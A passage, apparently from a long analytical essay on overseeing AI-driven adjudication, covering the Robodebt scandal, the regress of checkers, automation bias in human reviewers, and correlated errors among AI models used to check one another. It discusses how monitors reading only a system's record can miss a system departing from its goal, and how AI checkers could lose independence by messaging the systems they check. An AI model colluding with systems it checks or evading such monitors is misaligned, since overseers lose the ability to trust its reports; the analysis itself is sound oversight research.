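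The rulings did have some effect inside the government. Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017, and the following year he published an article attacking the scheme. The commission found too little evidence to infer that anyone had dropped him to prevent scrutiny. His article and another tribunal ruling led the Department of Social Services to ask a law firm for advice. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that the averaging was impermissible, but the department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

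Robodebt weakens one part of the argument for institutional oversight. Carney could see the error in a single case, so he did not need a sample of 1,475 files to find it. But he lacked the power to suspend the scheme. A body with that power could have stopped it in 2015 by reading the rule for calculating debts and asking whether the law allowed it.

However, Australia already had several standing bodies that might have helped. According to the preface to the commission's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner, the Office of Legal Services Coordination and the tribunal failed to present "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance". Another body would achieve little if it couldn't get information or make anyone act on its findings.

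Many of the recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) deal with these weaknesses. The commission asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and to let independent experts examine the algorithms. It also wanted departments to tell senior officials about significant tribunal rulings, the tribunal's successor to publish those rulings, and department heads to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. The Australian Government says it has accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. But the commission did not ask for the auditing body to be able to suspend a system, so an operator could still ignore its findings.

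### Who checks the last checker?

If an oversight body checks the tribunal, somebody has to check the oversight body, and somebody else has to check them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that adding more automated monitors can't end this regress. Suppose two runs of a system leave identical records, but only one run has departed from its goal. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record wouldn't help. Somebody has to bring in information from outside the record, for example by looking up a citation in a law library.

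Li and colleagues compare this to a problem in mathematical logic. A consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A logician can add its consistency as a new assumption, but the resulting stronger system can't prove its own consistency either. Alan Turing studied what happens when this process continues indefinitely. No mechanical test can always tell which ways of continuing are valid. This is only an analogy, since a tribunal can work well without a mathematical proof that it makes no mistakes.

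Li and colleagues end the chain of checkers at a person or institution with the authority to set the standard. In the builder's case, the parties agreed on the words "became aware", and a court can decide what they mean without a further checker to authorise its reading. But this settles only who may decide what counts as correct. Whoever sets the standard may choose a bad one, or fail to notice that the system doesn't follow it. Robodebt followed the standard the government had set, and that standard was unlawful. Li and colleagues accept that their framework can't establish whether a standard is legitimate.

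Another solution is to have institutions check each other, so that none goes unchecked. A court could overrule the oversight body, an auditor could examine its methods, and a parliament could question its members. This offers better protection against a dishonest operator, who would have to deceive or control several institutions. But each institution may assume another has dealt with a problem. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), an official told the royal commission that she hadn't read advice central to her job. "I'd made the assumption these things had been resolved," she said. Mutual checks therefore need firm rules about who must report a problem, to whom, and who must respond.

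A tribunal could also accept that the regress never ends and stop adding checks when another one isn't worth the money. Suppose each new layer of checking costs the invented tribunal $100,000 a year, corrects half of the remaining errors and adds no new ones. The first layer corrects 200 decisions at $500 each, and the second corrects 100 at $1,000 each. By the sixth, each correction costs $16,000, which is more than the builder's whole claim. This is a sensible way to plan a budget, but it assumes that each layer catches errors that the earlier ones missed. If the checkers at every layer misread notice clauses in the same way, the builder would still lose after all six checks.

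These answers work best together. Someone with authority has to define a correct decision, and cost can determine how many checks to run. But neither helps much if the operator hides the results, so a tribunal also needs institutions that can investigate each other.

### Capture, delay and the individual litigant

An oversight body can become too close to the people it supervises. It depends on them for information, and a software company may claim that its test results are trade secrets. Caputo would write audit rights into government contracts and let courts examine confidential material under protective orders. Deferring to audits makes such safeguards more important, because an operator that influenced one audit could gain protection for every decision the system makes. Yorke notes that the EU's AI Act lets providers of the relevant high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

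Governments can also abolish oversight bodies that might criticise them. Australia's Administrative Review Council monitored how administrative law worked in practice and advised the attorney-general. The government abolished it before the Robodebt scandal, and Crikey argues that it could have warned about the scheme. The royal commission into Robodebt recommended bringing it back or creating something similar. A body is harder to abolish if legislation protects it, though a parliament can still change the law.

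Institutions tend to be slow as well. Robodebt was attracting heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government relied on averaging for almost three more years. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report on them, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), appeared in March 2026, more than six years after the averaging stopped. The invented tribunal makes about 33 wrong decisions a month, so it would make about 400 more during a year-long investigation. The body could limit the harm by acting before it was certain. If it suspected a problem with notice clauses, it could send those 50 cases a year to human arbitrators and let the system keep deciding the rest.

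For the builder, the most serious objection is that overseeing the whole system may not change the result of their case. An audit of 1,475 decisions would find about 59 errors and leave around 341 in the decisions it didn't cover. Suspending the system would protect future builders but not those who had already lost. To help them, the body would have to search for every decision affected by the same mistake and have the power to reopen it. For notice disputes, this would take only 250 hours for 50 files. But under typical arbitration rules, nobody could correct the awards, because the mistake is not clerical.

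This problem is harder for courts when they review large public systems. Caputo points out that cancelling every decision made by a flawed system could leave millions of people without a settled decision, including many whom the flaw never affected. He would often prefer courts to send the matter back to the agency and leave the decisions in force in the meantime, but accepts that cancellation may be necessary if the system has systematically denied benefits to people entitled to them.

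A builder therefore still needs a way to challenge the decision in their own case, and this could become harder if courts defer to audits. Caputo would let the builder use the dossier to identify a flaw in the system, but a $10,000 claim won't pay for many hours of an expert's time. The builder's best argument is that the contract says "became aware", and making it doesn't require an expert. A court should be willing to hear that argument however well the system performed in its last audit.

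## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

The invented tribunal's reviewers caught 25% of the wrong decisions when they spent half an hour on each file and 80% when they spent five hours, but those figures were made up. Real reviewers might do worse because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They might also reject good recommendations because a machine produced them, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats these as opposing problems, so reducing one could make the other worse.

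The best evidence comes from studies of lay people given wrong advice about defendants, judges given risk scores, and law students who used a language model to check debt claims. None of these studies directly measures how often experienced adjudicators catch mistakes in full decisions drafted by a language model.

### Lay people with wrong advice

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 lay people from Spain to judge three criminal cases online. In each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. A supposed AI system, scripted by the researchers, then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

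About half the participants saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The others judged the defendant first and saw the rating afterwards. In the third case, where the rating was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first.

The advantage of judging first didn't last. When those participants then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer. In the other group, 34.2% gave the right answer at the same step, and the difference could be due to chance.

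Of the 150 people shown the wrong rating, only 25 endorsed it. Another 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 chose the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. Some would probably have chosen it anyway, but the advice seems to have left many people less sure of what they had read. A reviewer at the invented tribunal can't answer "medium", and if they are unsure about a draft, the easiest thing to do is sign it.

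A second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, with no ambiguous statements. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who judged before seeing the AI's advice gave an average guilt rating of 18.1 when the witnesses pointed to innocence and 79.8 when they pointed to guilt. People who had already seen the wrong advice gave average ratings of 28.2 and 70.8. Once the wrong advice was visible, only about 30% of each group got all three cases right. Correct advice brought no clear benefit.

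These participants weren't lawyers, and the scripted system gave a rating without reasons. It was also wrong a third of the time, so they had more cause for distrust than the tribunal's reviewers, who see an error in only one draft out of 25.

### Judges with risk scores

The field evidence on judges concerns much simpler software. Some American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. One of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for nine factors. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on these tools and conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

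The strongest study they cover is the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but they would have made many of the same decisions without it, so it changed their decisions less often than that. Their error rates about who would reoffend did not differ significantly from the control group's. The judges may also have been right to ignore the recommendations when they did. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), who analysed the trial, found that the recommendations misclassified more defendants than the judges did and were unnecessarily harsh about cash bail.

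Judges differ in how well they use their power to override an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm. These judges seemed to use details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, well. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges departed from algorithmic recommendations in ways that led to longer sentences for black defendants. An average across a whole court can hide both useful and harmful overrides.

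Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in this research, and in Virginia the recommendations lost influence over time. Agudo and colleagues, however, cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The procedure may partly explain why officials rarely disagree. They can confirm or modify a rating, but a second person has to approve any change, so agreeing takes less work.

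The reassuring American results on risk scores may not apply to language models. A risk score is one number, and a judge can decide about bail without it, but a draft award contains the facts, the reasons and the order, so a reviewer who rejects it may have to write a replacement.

### Law students with a language model

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the claimant can ask for a default judgment. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 such requests in debt cases each year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as an expired time limit. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that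 the company should have corrected before judgment.

The researchers then built the Default Assistant, which uses the language model GPT-4.1 to search the file, indicate whether each legal requirement is satisfied, and link its explanation to the relevant quotations and tables. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen half of the students worked without the assistant.

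Students who used the AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had got right. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. Errors fell by 62% on the balance of the debt when the original lender wrote it off, by 48% on the debtor's address and by 47% on the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing. These requirements involved finding facts scattered over many pages.

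In a sample of 92 requests to the court, the audit found six with defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had rejected none of them on those grounds. Automation bias can't explain this, because staff reviewed the files manually. They averaged four minutes per case, and a typical file had about 55 pages, so they spent roughly four seconds per page.

### When review makes things worse

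Because the invented tribunal's correct decisions far outnumber its errors, even a low rate of wrongful reversals can cancel the benefit of review. A reviewer who catches half of the 400 errors but wrongly reverses 2% of the 9,600 correct decisions removes 200 errors and adds 192. That leaves 392, only eight fewer than with no review. If the reviewer wrongly reverses 3%, the total is 488, which is 88 more than with no review.

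Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the reversals are correct, because each correct reversal removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error. The tribunal can check whether this is so by asking an expert to examine a sample of the reversals. It doesn't need to know how many errors the reviewer missed.

The students in Los Angeles often failed this test. The number of defects in the study lets us calculate how accurate they would have been if they had accepted every case without reading it.

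| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Accuracy if students accepted everything | Accuracy without the assistant | Accuracy with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 84% | 78% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 91% | 85% | 92% |
| Request consistent with the original claim | 18 | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Balance when written off | 14 | 93% | 86% | 95% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 97% | 88% | 93% |

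Without the assistant, the students did worse on all five requirements than they would have done by accepting everything. With it, they did better than accepting everything on the three requirements that had defects.

This doesn't mean the court should stop reading the files. The students were beginners, and the two kinds of mistake do unequal harm. If the court wrongly rejects a company's request, the company can often supply better evidence, but a person who wrongly loses by default may have money taken from their wages. In the builder's case the harms are closer to equal, because either mistake costs one side $10,000.

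A tribunal can protect its correct decisions by asking a second reviewer to confirm each reversal. Suppose the second reviewer approves 90% of the correct reversals and 30% of the mistaken ones. Even if the first reviewer wrongly reverses 3% of the correct decisions, the second review cuts the number of wrong decisions from 488 to 306. The second reviewer reads only the reversals, which also number 488, so the extra work is fairly small. But if only reversals are checked, first reviewers may stop making them, as the officials in Catalonia perhaps did. Sending the second reviewer some unchanged drafts as well would reduce that pressure.

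### Why reviewers miss errors

Agudo and colleagues suspect that their participants were anchoring, which means starting from the first answer they saw and adjusting it too little. In the notice dispute, a reviewer who starts from the draft's count of 32 days between 1 March and 2 April will probably check the subtraction, which is correct, and may never ask why the count begins on 1 March.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on software. A reviewer with half an hour to check a construction file faces both a complex task and time pressure.

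Reviewers also get little practice when errors are rare. A reviewer who catches a quarter of the tribunal's errors will notice one in every 100 drafts and miss three. Unless they learn about those three, they will reasonably conclude from what they have seen that the system is 99% accurate and that close reading is mostly a waste of time.

Fluent writing can hide a mistake too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70–74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%, and their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. One of the judges who examined their work warned that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The models included GPT-4.1, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the mistakes newer models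 still make may be harder to spot, because reviewers can no longer rely on clumsy writing as a warning.

### Remedies

The benefit of judging first disappeared once people saw the wrong advice, so Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human make the decision, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee resolve any disagreement. This gives up much of the labour saved by automation. A version that needs less labour would ask the reviewer to record one or two key findings before opening the draft. If the reviewer recorded that the builder became aware of the leak on 10 March, the software could flag that the draft counts from 1 March. The experiments did not test this version.

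Linked evidence lets a reviewer check a recommendation quickly. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier studies found that free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while verifiable explanations reduced that reliance. Their experiment can't show how much the links helped, because no group received the recommendations without them.

The benefit also depends on what the system links to. If the draft links to the notice clause, the reviewer will see the words "became aware" and may spot the mistake. If it links only to a report that the pipe began leaking on 1 March, the wrong answer will look well supported. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the interface shapes how judges use a language model's text, so a court that buys such a system should test the interface as well as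 the model.

A tribunal could also plant errors, as airport security software does when it adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags. The tribunal might add 200 drafts with known errors to the year's 10,000 and remove them before they reach the parties. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 100 of its 5,000 review hours. The tribunal could then estimate its overall catch rate to within about seven percentage points and give reviewers feedback on what they miss. Estimates for individual reviewers would be less precise. If a reviewer caught 10 out of 20 planted errors, their true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

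Planted errors help only if they resemble real ones. If most are invented citations, reviewers will become good at finding those and may still miss the notice clause. The legal studies above used known errors to measure people's performance, but did not test whether planting errors in everyday work makes reviewers more careful.

### If the model is better than the judge

Human review is less clearly useful if the machine is the better lawyer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but the defendant's portrayal did not, though it had some influence on the judges.

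In a later test, AI models and human judges decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Eric Posner's April 2026 lecture, the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

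Posner himself doubts that models should replace judges. In a close case, he says, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". He thinks that judges sometimes have good reasons to depart from a rule, and that models learn the official account of how courts decide rather than the real one. He also points out that law students tend to apply rules as rigidly as the models do. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, was amused by the war crimes paper's version of this argument, that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like a student. The argument assumes that the professionals were right to let sympathy influence them, which the experiment can't establish.

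The builder needs rigid rule-following for the notice clause. It might work less well for the site manager's email asking the builder to hold back the formal notice, because the builder's best argument there may be that enforcing the deadline would be unfair.

Even a human who makes more mistakes than the machine can improve the results. Suppose the tribunal's system gets 4% of claims wrong, a human who decides the same claims alone gets 10% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Since each claim either succeeds or fails, they will disagree on 1,320 of the 10,000 claims. The human will be right on 360 of these and the system on 960. If the human's decision always stands, the number of wrong decisions rises from 400 to 1,000. But if a third person decides the disputed claims and gets 90% of them right, the number falls to 172, made up of 132 disputed claims and 40 on which the system and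 the first human made the same mistake.

As models improve, a human reviewer's disagreement is still a useful warning, but letting the reviewer overrule the system alone becomes more dangerous. This assumes that the reviewer decides without seeing the system's draft, which takes far longer than half an hour, and that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the system's.

### Who finds the errors in practice

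In 2025 two American federal judges, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, the parties had pointed out allegations that did not exist, misstated outcomes of earlier cases and made-up quotations. Both judges had issued their rulings with these errors, though anyone could have caught them by comparing the rulings with the record.

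The litigants had some advantages over a busy judge, since they knew what they had alleged and had a strong reason to read every line. A party to a case before the AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator has the same motive but sees the award only when it is final. The two withdrawals also do not show how many similar errors nobody noticed. Parties will find a made-up quotation more easily than a misapplied notice clause.

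People without lawyers are the least likely to object. Worledge and colleagues cite estimates that about three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one person who can't afford a lawyer, and that defendants in Los Angeles respond to only 6% of debt collection cases. Their audit suggests the court there may issue more than a thousand erroneous default judgments in these cases every year.

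Review on request can therefore make an evenly distributed error rate unequal. Suppose 200 of the tribunal's 400 wrong decisions harm people with lawyers and 200 harm people without them. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second ask for a review, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they review, 88 wrong decisions remain among people with lawyers and 168 among people without. The tribunal could narrow this gap by automatically reviewing cases in which the losing party had no lawyer or did not take part. The Default Assistant was built for such cases, where nobody is arguing the other side.

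### A trial with real reviewers

A better trial would use the people who do the job, give them their usual caseload and include errors that the researchers know about. It would also have to test the reviewers and the software together. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show why. In their experiment, people estimated test-takers' maths scores with the help of averages for similar test-takers. They underestimated women's scores when the averages ignored sex, but the gap between their estimates for men and women disappeared when the averages took sex into account. Someone who examined only the software might have expected the averages that ignored sex to produce the smaller gap.

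The invented tribunal could run such a trial in about a year. It would randomly split its reviewers into two groups, one that sees each draft immediately and one that has to record its key findings first. Each group would get 3,750 drafts, including 150 with planted errors. If reviewers catch 25% of the planted errors with one method and 40% with the other, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference, though it would need more drafts if individual reviewers vary a lot. At half an hour per draft, the two groups would need 3,750 hours in total. Experts would also have to examine every reversal of a draft without a planted error, to count how many correct decisions the reviewers wrongly reversed. At five hours each, 200 reversals would take another 1,000 hours.

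Counting the system's own mistakes, about 8% of the drafts would be wrong, twice the normal rate. This might make the reviewers slightly more alert than usual. Planting fewer errors would be more realistic, but the trial would then need many more drafts.

The planted errors should include misapplied rules as well as wrong dates and citations. Planted errors can't test how reviewers handle disputes about when a builder "ought reasonably" to have found a leak, because those disputes have no agreed answer. Instead, the tribunal could give half the reviewers a draft that chooses an early date and the other half a draft that chooses a late one. If most reviewers in each half sign the draft they receive, the outcome depends on the software's draft rather than the reviewers' judgment.

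## Are the checkers independent of what they check?

Many of the checks described so far work well only if the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. A checker is statistically independent if it is equally likely to get a case wrong whether or not the system's draft is wrong. It is institutionally independent if the system's operator can't influence what it reports. An auditor whom the operator can't dismiss might still use the same language model as the tribunal, and an operator might run an excellent solver but ignore its results.

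### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose the invented tribunal has a second AI system decide every claim without seeing the draft. Each system gets 4% of claims wrong. If *p* is that error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between the two systems' errors, the chance that both are wrong about a claim is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two systems each decide 4% of claims wrongly. The correlation between their errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the systems always err on the same claims. With unrelated errors, both systems are wrong on 0.04² = 0.0016 of the claims, or 16 out of 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 0.0016 + 0.5 × 0.0384 = 0.0208 of the claims, or 208 out of 10,000. Since each claim either succeeds or fails, two systems that are both wrong reach the same result, and nobody sees a reason to review the claim.

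| Correlation | Claims both get wrong | Draft errors the second system exposes | Claims on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 384 | 768 |
| 0.25 | 112 | 288 | 576 |
| 0.5 | 208 | 192 | 384 |
| 0.75 | 304 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

Both systems are 96% accurate in every row, so the tribunal can't tell which row applies by testing them separately. Counting how often they agree can be misleading too. At a correlation of 0.5, they disagree half as often as independent systems would. An operator might present this as evidence of reliability, although the check is half as useful.

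### Condorcet's jury theorem

Validator networks apply the same idea to larger groups. GenLayer bases its claim to accuracy on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Several people vote between two answers, one of which is right. If each voter is equally accurate, is right more than half the time and makes mistakes independently of the others, a majority of three or more (an odd number) is more accurate than one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Five validators who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority with probability

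10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Now suppose that half the cases depend on a shared signal, such as a passage in a popular textbook, which all five validators follow and which is right 80% of the time. In those cases, five votes are no more accurate than one. The group's overall accuracy falls to about 87%, the average of 94% in the other cases and 80% in these. Even with thousands of validators, it could not exceed 90%.

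The condition that validators are right more than half the time can also fail. A validator who is right about 80% of all claims might be right about 40% of notice disputes, because counting from the leak gives a tidy answer. A majority of five such validators would be right only 32% of the time, and a larger group would do worse. The theorem also assumes that people vote for the answer they believe, which they may not do if they earn money by joining the majority.

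Researchers often summarise shared mistakes as an effective number of independent votes. For *n* voters with an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five validators with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more validators with the same correlation could never raise that above two. But an average correlation can hide a majority that always votes together. Suppose three of the five validators run the same model, while the other two are unrelated to it and to each other. Three of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other seven have 0, so the average is 0.3 and the formula gives 2.3 effective votes. Yet the three identical validators always form a majority, so the network always gives their model's answer.

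### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models, mainly using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

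The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that both err. If two models with unrelated errors each got 4% of 10,000 questions wrong, both would be wrong on about 16, and a 60% match would mean about ten identical wrong answers. The builder's claim has only one possible wrong result, so two models that are both wrong about it always match. For such claims, the tribunal needs to know how often both models fail on the same case.

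Buying the checker from another company may not help much. On the leaderboard with the 60% figure, after Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy, models from the same company were only about two percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer than models from different companies. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, whoever made them. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a tribunal would have learned very little by using one to check the other. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

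Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap with a score called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that two models would pick the same answer, given the probabilities that each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. The score is 0 if the models agree only as often as independent ones would, and higher if they make similar mistakes. The invented tribunal could calculate a simple version from the results alone. At a correlation of 0.5, its two systems agree on 96.16% of claims, while independent ones would agree on 92.32%. The score is (96.16 − 92.32) / (100 − 92.32) = 0.5, the same as the correlation.

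Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

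Hiding the name of the model that wrote the draft wouldn't solve this, because an AI judge can favour a related model's draft without recognising it, just by making the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A checker that wrongly counts the builder's 28 days from the leak would approve a draft that does the same. If the tribunal bought a better system that correctly counted from 10 March, the checker would report the correct date as a mistake.

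Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. They did not establish why, and they could measure this similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

### Newer models and legal questions

The problem persists in more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent models would. In the invented tribunal, two systems with that correlation would get the same 231 claims wrong. Across all the leading models tested, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs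 of Google's Gemini models.

Some of these shared "errors" may be errors in the answer key. If the key wrongly lists the first response as better, three good models will disagree with it and appear to fail together. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the answers in the key, and the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used weaker models, which make many mistakes of their own. For a model that appears wrong only 8% of the time, a few wrong answers in the key could account for much of the overlap with other models' errors.

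When many models agree, they can be wrong far more often than independent models would be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. Together, the nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent models. Asking them to reason step by step raised the average correlation between models from 0.39 to 0.46.

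None of these tasks is much like deciding a building dispute. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest legal evidence. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of this gap was due to the weaker models, some of which scored below 60%. But the average score was about 75%, and a majority vote of 15 models with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent.

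Agreement among the models was still evidence that an answer was right. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so when they all chose the same answer, they were right at least 95% of the time. One of those five questions depended on a document that the models hadn't received, and Manrique and colleagues classed another as ambiguous.

Combining different models can help with some legal tasks. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a legal statement follows from given articles of a civil code. A group of models from different families answered 91.9% of the validation questions correctly, compared with 87.2% for the best group made from a single model with several prompts. The mixed group corrected 73% of mistakes about words such as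 "all" and "some" but only 40% of missed negations, a mistake that several models from the same family tended to make together. But in *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges of non-legal answers, the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

### Who controls the checker?

Even if the two systems' errors were unrelated, the tribunal's operator could weaken the check. If one company supplies both systems, it may lose a customer if its checker reports many mistakes in its drafting software. A second supplier doesn't have this conflict, but the two systems may still have learned from the same material. If both trained on past decisions in which the tribunal counted notice periods from the start of the delay, both could learn the wrong rule.

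Funding can lead even an honest operator to choose a worse checker. In the table above, a checker with unrelated errors disagrees with the drafts on 768 claims, and one with a correlation of 0.5 disagrees on 384. If a person spends five hours on each disagreement, the first checker requires 3,840 hours of work a year and the second 1,920. An operator who pays for those hours may prefer the second checker, which seems just as accurate and causes less trouble, although it misses 192 more errors.

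Whoever appoints the reviewers can influence them. If the operator prefers to appoint arbitrators who sign drafts unchanged, others who want more work may learn to do the same. Drawing reviewers at random from a list maintained by someone other than the operator would weaken that incentive.

The operator has the strongest reason to switch off a checker when the checker finds an expensive mistake. If the checker revealed that the system had misread 40 notice clauses, the operator might call the checker unreliable and cancel its contract. AI checkers could also lose their independence by exchanging messages with the systems they check, so the tribunal should prevent this.

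### Does automation centralise power?

Valvoda and colleagues argue that this problem is inherent in automating legal roles. Legal expertise currently belongs to many judges and lawyers, who mostly work separately and so can check one another. England alone has 3,174 judicial posts. Automation saves money by involving fewer people in each case, which leaves fewer people who might object. Better software would not solve this, and might make it worse by giving courts a reason to automate more.

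They think the danger is greater for judges than for lawyers. Judges in common law countries make rules that bind other people, and a state that values consistency may want them all to use one system. Law firms compete and can choose different tools, although one or two suppliers might eventually dominate that market too. A fast automated court could also apply a bad new precedent in thousands of cases before anyone had time to challenge it.

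Disagreement between judges can expose errors. Suppose 50 arbitrators each hear one notice dispute, and 20 of them count the notice period from the wrong date. Lawyers will notice the conflicting awards and argue about them, and a court may eventually settle the question. If a single system makes the same mistake in all 50 disputes, its decisions will look consistent, but more builders will lose and they will have fewer decisions to cite in their favour.

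Defenders of automation can reply that human courts aren't very independent either. Judges often attended the same law schools, learned from the same textbooks and read each other's judgments. Valvoda and colleagues acknowledge that judges already share an employer, the state. Some shared outlook is also desirable. Once an appeal court has held that a notice period runs from discovery, every lower court should follow that ruling, even though they will all repeat the mistake if the appeal court is wrong.

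The limited evidence suggests that people share fewer mistakes than models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimated that ten human answers to the sentence questions were worth about four to six independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with two to two and a half for the nine models. But the right answer was whatever most of those same people chose, which favoured the humans. Neither comparison involved judges, whose shared training might make their errors more alike than those of ordinary people.

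The reply also leaves out the difference in control. The operator of an automated tribunal could change how it reads a notice clause with one update, and the parties might never find out. No one can change how 3,174 judges read that clause overnight, and an attempt to pressure them would probably leak. So even if human judges shared as many mistakes as AI models do, replacing them with a single system would still concentrate power.

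### Four remedies

#### Different developers

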